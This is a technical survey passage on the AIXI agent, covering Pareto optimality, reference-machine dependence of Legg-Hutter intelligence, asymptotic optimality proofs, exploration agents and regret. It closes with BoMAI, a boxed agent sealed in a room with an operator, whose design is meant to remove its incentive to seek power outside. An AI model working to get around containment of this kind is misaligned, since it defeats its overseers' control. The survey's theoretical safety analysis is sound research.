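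*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents Pareto optimality as a merit of AIXI, even though AIXI is uncomputable. It adds that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A year later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including Google's system.

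In a small class, the criterion does exclude some policies. In environments A and B from the worked example in the opening section, going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, and going right gives it with probability 1/4 in A and 3/4 in B. A *learner* goes right first, then repeats right if it received 1 and switches to left if it received 0. A *contrarian* also goes right first, but then makes the opposite choice.

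| Environment | Value of the learner | Value of the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4375 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.6875 | 0.5625 |
| C, described below | 0.5 | 1 |

The learner does better than the contrarian in both A and B, so the contrarian is not Pareto optimal if those are the only environments. But the class of all computable environments also contains C, which gives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever the agent does, and at the second step gives 1 for left and 0 for right. In C, the contrarian goes left at the second step and the learner goes right, so the learner does worse and no longer dominates the contrarian.

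The general proof uses an environment like C, built for each rival policy, which Leike and Hutter call a buddy environment. Suppose some rival does at least as well as π in every environment and strictly better in one. Their values differ there, so they choose different actions after some history h that both can reach, at a step k with Γₖ above zero. The buddy environment replays the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action at step k and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies get the same rewards before step k. From then on π gets 1 at every step and the rival gets 0, so π's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁. This contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well everywhere.

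The program for the buddy environment needs only one finite list of percepts and one action, so it exists even if π is uncomputable. The theorem therefore covers all policies. Leike and Hutter point out that the buddy environment has finitely many internal states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial for classes of environments much smaller than the full computable class.

Leike's thesis extends the proof to stochastic policies. At the first history where the two policies' action probabilities differ, π takes some action more often than the rival, and the buddy environment rewards that action. If π takes it with probability 0.6 at the first step and the rival with probability 0.5, π's value in that environment is higher by 0.1. If the policies first differ at a later step, the environment should reward the action only when it follows the earlier actions in that history, so that what the policies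 do after other histories can't cancel the advantage.

Buddy environments also show that no ranking of two deterministic policies survives every change of mixture, if the policies differ in value anywhere. Suppose the policies first disagree at step k, and give π's buddy environment weight q. The rest of the mixture can favour the rival by at most 1 − q, so π scores higher whenever

q · Γₖ/Γ₁ > 1 − q

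If the two policies' first actions differ, any q above 1/2 is enough. With γ = 0.9 and a first disagreement at step 45, q must exceed about 0.9904. The rival policy also has a buddy environment, so another mixture reverses their ranking.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both nontrivial and independent of the universal machine. Asymptotic optimality meets both conditions, but AIXI lacks it in general (see the next section).

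### What could justify the weights

Legg-Hutter intelligence ranks policies unambiguously once an examiner has fixed a mixture, but the ranking is only as well justified as the choice of that mixture.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, but still listed among the measure's merits that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". The 2015 corollaries don't directly refute the expectation about simple machines, since the bad machines are ordinary machines with an extra rule added and so may not count as simple. But the rule for a first-action trap is very short, so only a strict definition of "simple" would exclude it, and as the previous section described, attempts to single out a natural machine have not succeeded.

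Some critics reject the principle behind the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for its dependence on the machine and its bias towards simple environments. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. This is too strong as a general claim. For each string of 1,000 bits, there is an environment that begins by showing the agent that string. Each of these environments needs a program of at most about 1,000 + c bits, where c is the length of the instructions. The 2^1000 environments therefore have a joint weight of at least about 2^(−c), although nearly all of them have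 a complexity far above 100 bits. How much they affect the score depends on c, which depends on the machine.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies intelligence per unit of energy, starts from the Legg-Hutter formula but makes it practical to evaluate by replacing the uncomputable sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. The evaluator chooses the weights openly. Some comparisons also stop depending on the weights, because a finite list need not contain a buddy environment for every system. If one system does better on every task, it gets a higher total score under any weights that are not all zero.

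*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a large language model as the reference machine for a test that asks AI systems to continue sequences. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to encode a prompt that produces the continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes. A prompt needs more bits the lower the probability the model assigns it. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a short program for the sequence William I, William II, Henry I, whereas a program for a minimal Turing machine would have to spell out the names.

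With a reference model of 14 billion parameters, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models. The models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. This test shows a different way to defend a reference machine, which is to check whether its measure of complexity predicts what current systems find hard. A machine defended this way reflects human culture by design, whereas Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid dependence on any particular culture. The test also does not compute Legg-Hutter intelligence, and the examiner still has to pick a language model.

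### The measure in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is one point on it, superintelligence is much further along, and AIXI is at the end. The paper describes this use of the score as "not literal" and meant to give informal definitions some grounding.

They write that the choice of machine is "often considered irrelevant" but may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Their discussion does not mention the 2015 corollaries, which make this more than a practical problem. Seven bits are enough to lower AIXI's score from the maximum to below 0.008.

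The corollaries also limit the paper's claim that AIXI is "guaranteed to outperform more specialized algorithms eventually" as a set of benchmarks broadens and approaches the Legg-Hutter score. This holds if the benchmark's weights approach those of AIXI's own prior, but broadening the set does not by itself ensure that they do. The seven-bit trap mixture gives positive weight to every computable environment, yet a policy that always repeats one suitable action beats AIXI on it.

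The paper's informal definition of superintelligence depends less on how tasks are weighted. It requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Such a system will rank above those experts under almost any weighting of these tasks, unless the weights favour the few exceptions. AIXI's place at the end of the continuum isn't supported across weightings in this way, because AIXI is only guaranteed to beat other agents on average, under its own prior.

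## Checking whether AIXI with a fixed mixture learns to act optimally

AIXI's value measured from the first step depends heavily on the mixture, because the agent has not learned anything yet. A fairer test is to fix the mixture, let AIXI gather experience, and check whether its value approaches the best achievable value from the histories it reaches. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but for every universal mixture there is an environment in which it eventually gets only half of the available reward and never tries to get more.

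### AIXI learns the value of what it does

V(π, ν | h) is the value of policy π in environment ν from history h onward, and V*(ν | h) is the best value any policy can reach from there. The *gap* of a policy π is V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h), where μ is the true environment. AIXI learns to act optimally if its gap goes to zero.

AIXI's forecasts do become accurate in one respect. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class,

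V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history h gets longer, provided that π itself chose the actions in h. This is *on-policy convergence*, and Leike derives it in three steps. The mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that the mixture's forecasts of the entire future merge with the true probabilities. Finally, value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values can't differ by more than the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities.

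The result holds for every discount function because the forecasts merge for the whole future at once. The guarantee is weaker for the speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. Its forecasting errors vanish only on average, and only if the effective horizon is bounded and the environment is easy enough to compute.

On-policy convergence makes AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value accurate in the limit, but its estimates for other policies may still be badly wrong.

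### An agent that stops testing a button

In a small class of environments, an agent can forecast accurately and still fall far short of optimal behavior. The agent has two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The uncertain button gives 0 before some unknown step k and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent assigns weight 1/2 to the uncertain button never switching to 1, and weight 1/(2k(k + 1)) to each possible k. These weights add up to 1.

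If the agent tests the uncertain button at step s and gets 0, it can rule out every k up to s. The later values of k have a total weight of 1/(2(s + 1)), and "never" has a weight of 1/2, so the chance that the button will ever give a reward is now 1/(s + 2).

Suppose the discount is geometric with γ = 0.9. Another test is worth at most 1 if the tested button ever gives a reward. If it never does, the test is worth at most 0.45, because the agent gives up one step's reward. Always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5 in either case. Another test therefore can't be worthwhile once the chance that the tested button ever gives a reward falls below 1/11. This makes a failed test at step 10 or later the agent's last, so the agent makes at most ten failed tests in total.

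If the button starts giving reward after the last test, the agent gets 1/2 per step forever when it could get 1. Its forecasts are perfect, since it expects 1/2 and receives it. The prior is not dogmatic, because it gave even odds that the button would give reward at some point. The environment has no trap either, since the agent could press the other button at any time.

### The self-optimizing theorem

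Hutter proved a condition under which the gap does close. It applies to any countable class of environments and to the agent that maximises value in a mixture over that class. Let π be the policy that chose the actions so far and μ the true environment. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, where πₜ takes over at step t, such that for every environment ν in the class

V*(ν | h) − V(πₜ, ν | h) → 0

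with probability 1 on the histories h that π and μ generate. Then the Bayesian agent's gap in μ also goes to zero on those histories.

The proof averages the shortfalls over all environments, using their posterior weights. The Bayesian agent minimizes this average, so its average is no larger than that of πₜ, which goes to zero. The agent's shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by the posterior weight of μ, is one term of the average, so it also goes to zero. With probability 1, the posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number, so the shortfall in μ goes to zero too. This is the earlier bound of δ/w, with a δ that shrinks over time.

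### Whose histories the theorem needs

The condition applies to the histories that π and μ generate, not the ones that πₜ would have generated on its own. Leike reports that Hutter's 2005 statement of the theorem did not make this explicit and caused great confusion.

In the two-button class, a *tester* could press the uncertain button with probability 1/t at step t until the button gives a reward. These probabilities sum to infinity, so if the button ever starts giving rewards, the tester finds out with probability 1. The expected loss of reward from testing shrinks to zero over time, so the gap between the tester's value and the optimal value does too.

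The theorem applies on the tester's histories, so a Bayesian agent that took over from the tester late enough would act almost optimally. But the condition fails for the tester on the Bayesian agent's own histories. If the button has started giving reward without the agent noticing, and the tester takes over at a late step t, the tester will probably not press the button for a long time, so its gap is close to 1/2.

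Published definitions differ in which histories they use to compare values. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares an agent's value on its own histories with a fully informed agent's value on the histories that the informed agent generates. The theorem he states for this definition is false, because in the two-button class the tester satisfies the definition and the Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 does not. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, describe the property as convergence on every infinite history, which is much more demanding than convergence on the agent's own. Kim and Lee avoid the ambiguity by including the "historic policy" that generates the histories in their definition.

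### Why a growing horizon helps

The theorem is most useful when the condition holds from every history, because these include the histories that the Bayesian agent itself reaches. Hutter mainly applies the theorem to ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes, for agents whose effective horizon grows without bound.

Because the agent can get back to any state in such a process, πₜ can ignore everything before step t, explore the whole process from scratch, and then follow the best policy for what it found. Exploring enough to reach a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, regardless of t. The value lost to exploration depends on how much discount weight those steps carry.

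Suppose exploration takes 1,000 steps. With discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), exploration starting at step t accounts for a fraction 1000/(t + 1000) of the remaining weight. This fraction is 1 per cent at step 99,000 and keeps shrinking toward zero, so the condition holds. With geometric discounting at 0.99, the same 1,000 steps account for more than 99.99 per cent of the remaining weight whenever they start, and πₜ never gets close to the optimal value.

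The same change of discount solves the problem for the agent with two buttons. With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the single step that a test takes matters less and less over time. After a failed test at step s, testing again at step 2s + 2 is better than never testing again. The agent therefore never stops testing for good, and it eventually notices when the button starts to give reward.

Legg found that many familiar kinds of learning problem reduce to ergodic Markov decision processes, so the theorem applies fairly widely. But the agent's mixture must contain only such processes, since a dogmatic prior could otherwise stop the agent from learning to act optimally, even in an ergodic process. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence for infinite classes, which Legg calls a significant weakness in the theory.

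### Why traps get in the way

The class of all computable environments contains traps, and from some histories no sequence of policies can meet the theorem's condition. For example, the HeavenHell pair can be modified so that its two actions each open a door and the agent can also wait in front of the doors for a reward of 0.6 per step.

As long as the doors are closed, the best achievable value is 1 in both environments. A policy that waits forever has value 0.6 in each, and the values of a policy that opens a door immediately sum to 1 across the two. So no policy's values sum to more than 1.2, and every policy falls at least 0.4 short of the best achievable value in one of the environments. This still holds after a million steps of waiting, and with a longer horizon.

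A Bayesian agent that gives the two environments equal weight waits forever, because waiting earns 0.6 and it expects only 0.5 from either door, so its gap stays at 0.4. An agent that opens a door at random passes the test in both environments because, as noted earlier, even an agent in hell counts as successful. Lattimore and Hutter regard this oddity as unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent.

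The condition fails on some histories, but this alone does not show that AIXI with a universal mixture ever reaches them. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is optimal on average in the long run in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010.

### Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring

Leike gives a version of Orseau's proof that uses an environment μ with a safe action and an exploring action. The safe action always pays 1/2. The exploring action sends the agent into a corridor where every reward is 0. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is long enough that only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at entry is left when the agent gets out. For entry at step 100, the corridor is 44 steps long under geometric discounting at 0.9, and 9,900 steps long with the weights 1/(t(t + 1)).

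1. Suppose that AIXI enters the corridor infinitely often in μ. Each time it enters, at some step t, its true value is at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's forecast of its own value must also approach zero at those steps.
3. But μ is deterministic and gave every percept so far probability 1, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight w. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 in μ, so the mixture's forecast for that policy is at least w/2.
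4. AIXI maximises this forecast, so the forecast for its own policy can't fall below w/2. This contradicts step 2, so AIXI must stop entering the corridor after some step t₀.
5. Now let ν be an environment that is identical to μ up to step t₀, after which the exploring action pays 1 every time. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never takes that action again. It earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, which leaves a gap of exactly 1/2 at every later step.

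Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The corridor makes the argument work for every discount function. The agent with two buttons kept testing as its horizon grew because each test gave up a smaller share of its future reward. In Orseau's environment, however, the reward lost by exploring grows along with the horizon.

Orseau's result holds for every universal mixture, not only those with a dogmatic prior, which a sensible designer would avoid. The environment ν still depends on the mixture, because it has to change after AIXI's last visit to the corridor, which could be very late. If the shortest program for μ has 30 bits, μ has weight 2^(−30), and the contradiction appears only when 1/t is below 2^(−31), after about two billion steps.

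AIXI stops going through the corridor because it gives ν and every similar environment too little weight to justify another trip, though it still considers them possible. Its policy has the best average value under its own weights, but that doesn't guarantee that it learns to act optimally in every environment. On the class of all computable environments, no AIXI does.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

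Leike lists four versions of asymptotic optimality, which differ in how the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value goes to zero. Each version must hold in every environment of the class, on the histories that the policy itself generates.

| Type | What the gap must do |
|---|---|
| Strong | Go to zero with probability 1 |
| In mean | Have an expected size that goes to zero |
| In probability | Have a vanishing chance of exceeding any fixed size |
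| Weak | Go to zero with probability 1 when averaged over all steps so far |

Convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent here because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. Strong optimality implies all the others. Weak optimality and optimality in mean do not imply each other.

One of Leike's examples shows the difference between strong and weak optimality. A slot machine has one arm that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. A policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. With γ = 0.9, its gap is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it is not strongly optimal. But it makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and each adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps, so the average gap over that period is about 0.00002. As the mistakes become rarer, the average goes to zero, so the policy is weakly optimal in this environment.

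AIXI is neither strongly nor weakly optimal over all computable environments. Strong optimality requires the gap between the optimal value and AIXI's value to approach 0, while weak optimality requires only the average gap to approach 0. In at least one computable environment, the gap stays at 1/2, so its average also approaches 1/2.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result from AIXI to all deterministic policies. If the discount function is computable and its tail never reaches zero, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments.

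The proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives reward 0. Suppose a policy is about to play a block of consecutive downs that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, three downs are enough. The policy's value is then at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy therefore plays no such blocks after some step T.

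A second environment is identical up to step T. From then on, the last down of a full block gives reward 1, and so does every down after it. The policy never plays a full block, so it never receives these rewards and its value is at most 1/2. Playing down forever has value at least 3/4 (0.81 when γ = 0.9), so the policy's value is at least 1/4 below optimal from step T on.

Kim and Lee cite this theorem for the stronger claim that no deterministic policy can guarantee a long-run gap below 1/4. The 2011 proof does not quite establish this, because it proves the 1/4 bound only for policies that stop exploring. A policy that keeps playing blocks of downs might have a gap of little more than 1/8 in the first environment and discover the reward in the second.

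The claim is still correct, and Orseau's corridor gives a larger bound. If a deterministic policy enters the corridor infinitely often, its gap is at least 1/2 − 1/t whenever it is about to enter. If it stops entering, the environment can then change and leave the policy with a gap of 1/2 forever. So no deterministic policy can guarantee a long-run gap below 1/2 in every computable environment.

Determinism matters because a deterministic agent that is about to explore is certain to do so, and its value therefore already includes the full loss from exploring. An agent that enters the corridor with a probability of 1 per cent loses only about 1 per cent as much in expected value. The next section describes agents that use this fact.

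Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no *computable* deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise, so the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is 1 at every step. This argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't computable, but Orseau's does.

### How fast the horizon may grow

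Whether an uncomputable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal depends on the discount function. At any time, an environment can make a reward available only after a long run of unrewarding actions, so the agent has to keep exploring forever. Leike explains that each phase of exploration must last for a full effective horizon. The policy can be weakly optimal only if the fraction of its time spent in these phases tends to zero.

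With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), they can't. The tail from step t onward is Γₜ = 1/t, so the fraction of weight left after k more steps is

Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ = t/(t + k)

This falls to 0.01 when t + k = 100t, so the 0.01 horizon at time t is 99t steps. An agent that explores for one horizon from step t finishes at step 100t, having spent 99 per cent of its steps so far in that phase.

The next table compares this with geometric discounting and with a discount whose horizon grows more slowly. Each cell gives the 0.01 horizon at that age, then the share of the agent's life spent exploring once it has explored for one horizon.

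| Discount weights | Age 100 | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 steps, 82% | 459 steps, 4.4% | 459 steps, 0.05% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 113 steps, 53% | about 940 steps, 8.6% | about 9,200 steps, 0.9% |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 9,900 steps, 99% | 990,000 steps, 99% | 99,000,000 steps, 99% |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal when the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)). In their first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. In the second, a run of downs from some late step t to step 2t unlocks a reward of 1. If the policy makes such runs infinitely often in the first environment, its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 below the optimum. If it eventually stops making them, it misses the reward in the second environment, and its value stays at least 1/8 below the optimum.

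Lattimore later generalised the result. According to Leike, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal over all computable environments if, for some fraction, the effective horizon does not become negligible compared with the agent's age.

The two results about horizons set a lower and an upper limit on how fast the horizon can grow. For ergodic Markov decision processes, the self-optimizing theorem requires a horizon that grows without bound, so that a fixed amount of exploration takes up a shrinking share of it. For all computable environments, weak optimality of a deterministic policy requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies only the second requirement, the weights 1/(t(t + 1)) satisfy only the first, and the weights e^(−√t)/√t satisfy both.

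### A checklist for claims about learning

Legg credited Hutter with proving that universal agents learn to behave optimally wherever any general agent can. Four questions help to judge a claim like this.

- **Which environments does the mixture contain?** It isn't enough that the true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. The self-optimizing theorem covers this case only if the agent considers no other kind of environment.
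- **How does the agent discount?** Legg's sentence does not mention discounting, but the Bayesian agent with two buttons gives up testing under geometric discounting and never does with weights 1/(t(t + 1)).
- **Who generates the histories?** The claim is sound if some other policy has explored enough and the Bayesian agent then takes over. It fails if the agent has to gather the evidence itself.
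- **In what sense does the gap go to zero?** Strong optimality is out of reach for every deterministic policy over all computable environments. Weak optimality is possible there under geometric discounting, where Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that achieves it, but AIXI's gap can stay at 1/2 forever.

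## Adding exploration to close the gap

AIXI can fall short forever because it stops testing alternatives once it expects another test to lose more reward than it gains. Several other agents keep a Bayesian mixture but explore more than they would if they only maximized expected reward. They learn to act optimally in every environment of the class, each in at least one of the senses defined in the previous section. But they also explore where a mistake is permanent.

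### A path that unlocks at an unknown step

Leike uses a small class of environments to show how much exploration is necessary. A safe action gives a small reward at every step, and an exploring action gives none. In one environment, these rewards never change. In environment k, from step k onward, taking the exploring action at every step for one effective horizon leads to a reward of 1 forever.

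With γ = 0.9 and a horizon that covers half of the discount weight, the path takes 7 steps. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1/4 and the reward of 1 starts with the seventh step on the path. Walking an open path then has a value of 0.9^6, or about 0.53, while an agent that stays with the safe action gets 0.25.

The agent learns nothing from taking six steps along the path, because the rewards are 0 whether the path is open or closed. If it walks the whole path and finds it closed, it can rule out only the environments in which the path should already have opened. Infinitely many others remain, so the agent has to keep repeating the full walk throughout its lifetime.

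A common way to explore is to take a random action with a small probability that shrinks over time, such as 1/t at step t. This fails here because the chance of seven exploring actions in a row is at most about 1/t^7. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent completes only finitely many walks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this method is also weak when opportunities become rarer and rarer. If one comes only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent explores at those steps about once in total, on average. A slower decline in the probability would help, but there would be another environment where opportunities are rarer still.

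### BayesExp: exploring while there is enough to learn

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, bases its exploration on *information gain*, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. In the worked example, the agent gives environments A and B equal weight, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. It can expect its first action to remove about 0.19 bits. If it goes right and receives 0, it can expect the next action to remove about 0.14 bits.

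The designer chooses thresholds εₜ that fall towards zero. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon for the fraction εₜ.
2. If that gain is above εₜ, follow this policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take AIXI's action for one step.

If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. It gains more than εₜ of this on average in each exploration phase, so the number of phases by step t is at most on the order of 1/εₜ. Their total length is at most on the order of the horizon divided by εₜ, and this total must become negligible compared with t.

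With γ = 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, the horizon at step 10 billion is about 1,146 steps, and each bit of uncertainty allows at most 100,000 phases. For each bit, these phases take up at most about 1.1 per cent of the agent's steps so far, and the share keeps falling. With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), a single phase can take up most of the steps the agent has taken, so no choice of thresholds works.

Leike states the resulting theorem for any countable class of environments. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the agent's age. BayesExp can't be strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, because it is deterministic.

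### Thompson sampling: acting on one guess at a time

Thompson sampling is a 1933 method for choosing between uncertain options. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then samples again.

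In the two-button class from the previous section, AIXI with γ = 0.9 eventually stops pressing the uncertain button, while Thompson sampling keeps testing it. After a failed test at step 100, the environments in which the button starts giving reward later have a total weight of 1/102. The chance of drawing one in which the rewards have already started approaches 1/102 over time, so the agent typically tests the button again after a hundred or so draws.

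This works more generally because the agent learns from the rewards that follow its draws. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one can deliver, the agent tries that environment's best policy, receives less than predicted, and lowers the environment's weight. The agent may learn nothing from a draw that predicts too little reward. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent also draws environments whose best policies do well in the true one, and the resulting rewards are evidence against the environments that predicted too little. Leike and colleagues needed a different argument for the full proof, since in a random environment a lower reward than predicted may just be bad luck.

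A 2016 paper proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, with no extra condition on the discount function, but not strongly optimal. In the paper's counterexample, exploring takes two steps, and if there is nothing to find, turning back after the first would be better. The agent carries on because it has committed to its plan for a whole horizon. With γ = 0.9, its value falls at least 0.045 below the best achievable value infinitely often, with probability 1. The paper left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although later papers describe it as weakly optimal.

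### Deciding afresh at every step

The 2016 paper also left open whether any policy is strongly optimal over all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent called Inq is. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more information it expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take an exploring action. It makes a new random decision at each step, so completing a seven-step expedition requires choosing to explore at all seven steps. As less information remains to be gained, the probability of exploring goes to zero, and so does the expected loss.

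| Agent | Commitment | Optimality proved | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | One horizon, when the expected information is above a threshold | Weak | Never shrinks; grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | One horizon for each draw | In mean | None |
| Inq | None | Strong | Stays bounded |

Inq also needs a prior with finite entropy. The usual weights 2^(−K) don't have finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues multiply K by a number slightly above 1. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that agents can instead achieve asymptotic optimality by favouring optimistic hypotheses, for finite or compact classes of environments.

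More exploration can lower an agent's average reward under its own prior. Leike and colleagues describe a class of slot-machine problems in which a known arm always pays slightly less than 1, an unknown arm pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Suppose the best arm could be in any of 1,000 positions and the known arm pays 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm every time and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

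### What exploration does to a dogmatic prior

Suppose the punishing environment for a policy π has 127/128 of the weight and an ordinary mixture has the rest. AIXI may follow π forever. BayesExp, however, explores when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold εₜ. Testing whether the punishment is real has an expected gain of about 0.066 bits, which stays constant while the agent follows π because the odds don't change. With εₜ = 1/√t, the threshold falls below 0.066 at about step 230. If the agent has little else left to learn by then, it departs from π.

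Each time Thompson sampling draws an environment, it has a 127 in 128 chance of drawing the punishing one, and it then follows π for one horizon. With a horizon of 44 steps, it takes about 5,600 steps on average to draw a different environment.

A stronger prior delays both agents further. If the ordinary mixture has a share of only 2^(−20), BayesExp expects to gain about 0.00002 bits of information from testing the threat, and the threshold takes about 2.4 billion steps to fall that low. The emulation result therefore largely holds for value measured from the start of life. With γ = 0.9, an agent that agrees with π for 44 steps comes within 0.01 of π's value, and a sufficiently lopsided prior with finite entropy keeps BayesExp from exploring for that long. Even at odds of 127 to 1, Thompson sampling copies π for its first 44 steps with probability 127/128, which puts its value within 0.018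 of π's in every environment. Exploration removes the bias in the long run, but a designer can still decide how the agent behaves for any period chosen in advance.

### Why exploring everything is dangerous

In the previous section's example of two closed doors, a Bayesian agent with equal weights waits outside forever for a reward of 0.6 per step. BayesExp opens a door as soon as its threshold is below one bit, because opening either door would reveal which environment it is in. Thompson sampling draws one of the two environments and opens the door that leads to heaven in that environment. BayesExp and Thompson sampling each end up in hell half the time, and their average value is about 0.5, less than they would have got by waiting. Both are still asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better once it is in hell.

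Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger is general. They assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, and consider a strongly optimal agent and any computable plan it could carry out in some recognisable, recurring situation.

A strongly optimal agent must try the plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries the plan only, say, five times. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts in both, so it never makes the sixth attempt there either. Its value in that environment then stays below the best achievable value by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

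If each attempt at the plan carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent. With probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or opportunities to destroy itself stop recurring. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents in situations that keep making up a positive share of the agent's life. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq explore in this way even if the assumption about the true environment fails.

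Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though he might have been missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent that cannot rule out the possibility has to jump. Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

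### Regret when mistakes are reversible

*Regret* is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy over the first m steps minus that of the agent. It includes reward lost because earlier mistakes left the agent in a worse position. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. Sublinear regret is impossible in general, because in the HeavenHell example a wrong first action loses the agent one unit of reward at every step.

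Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is *recoverable*. In a recoverable environment, if an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, its expected value from then on approaches, as t grows, what it would have been under the best policy all along.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose undoing a mistake takes ten steps without reward, after which the agent can earn full reward.

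| Discount weights | Value lost if recovery starts at step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 65% | 65% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 5% | about 0.5% |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | about 0.1% | about 0.001% |

Under geometric discounting the loss never shrinks, so an environment counts as recoverable only if it allows faster and faster recovery.

The theorem states that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if the discount weights are always positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) fail the last condition. The weights e^(−√t)/√t meet all three, and they also make every partially observable decision process with finitely many states recoverable if the agent can always find its way between states.

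Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in such environments. The theorem gives no rate, so the average loss may take arbitrarily long to become small. Without recoverability, even the policy that maximizes discounted reward in a known environment can have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss later for an immediate gain.

### Letting a mentor explore

Another approach is to leave exploration to a human who already knows what to avoid. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), the agent's remaining uncertainty determines how often the human takes over. This differs from the single training phase discussed in an earlier section, where it is difficult to know when to end the training.

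The agent BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) acts in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. Events outside the room therefore can't affect the reward it is trying to earn, which is meant to remove its reason to seek power there.

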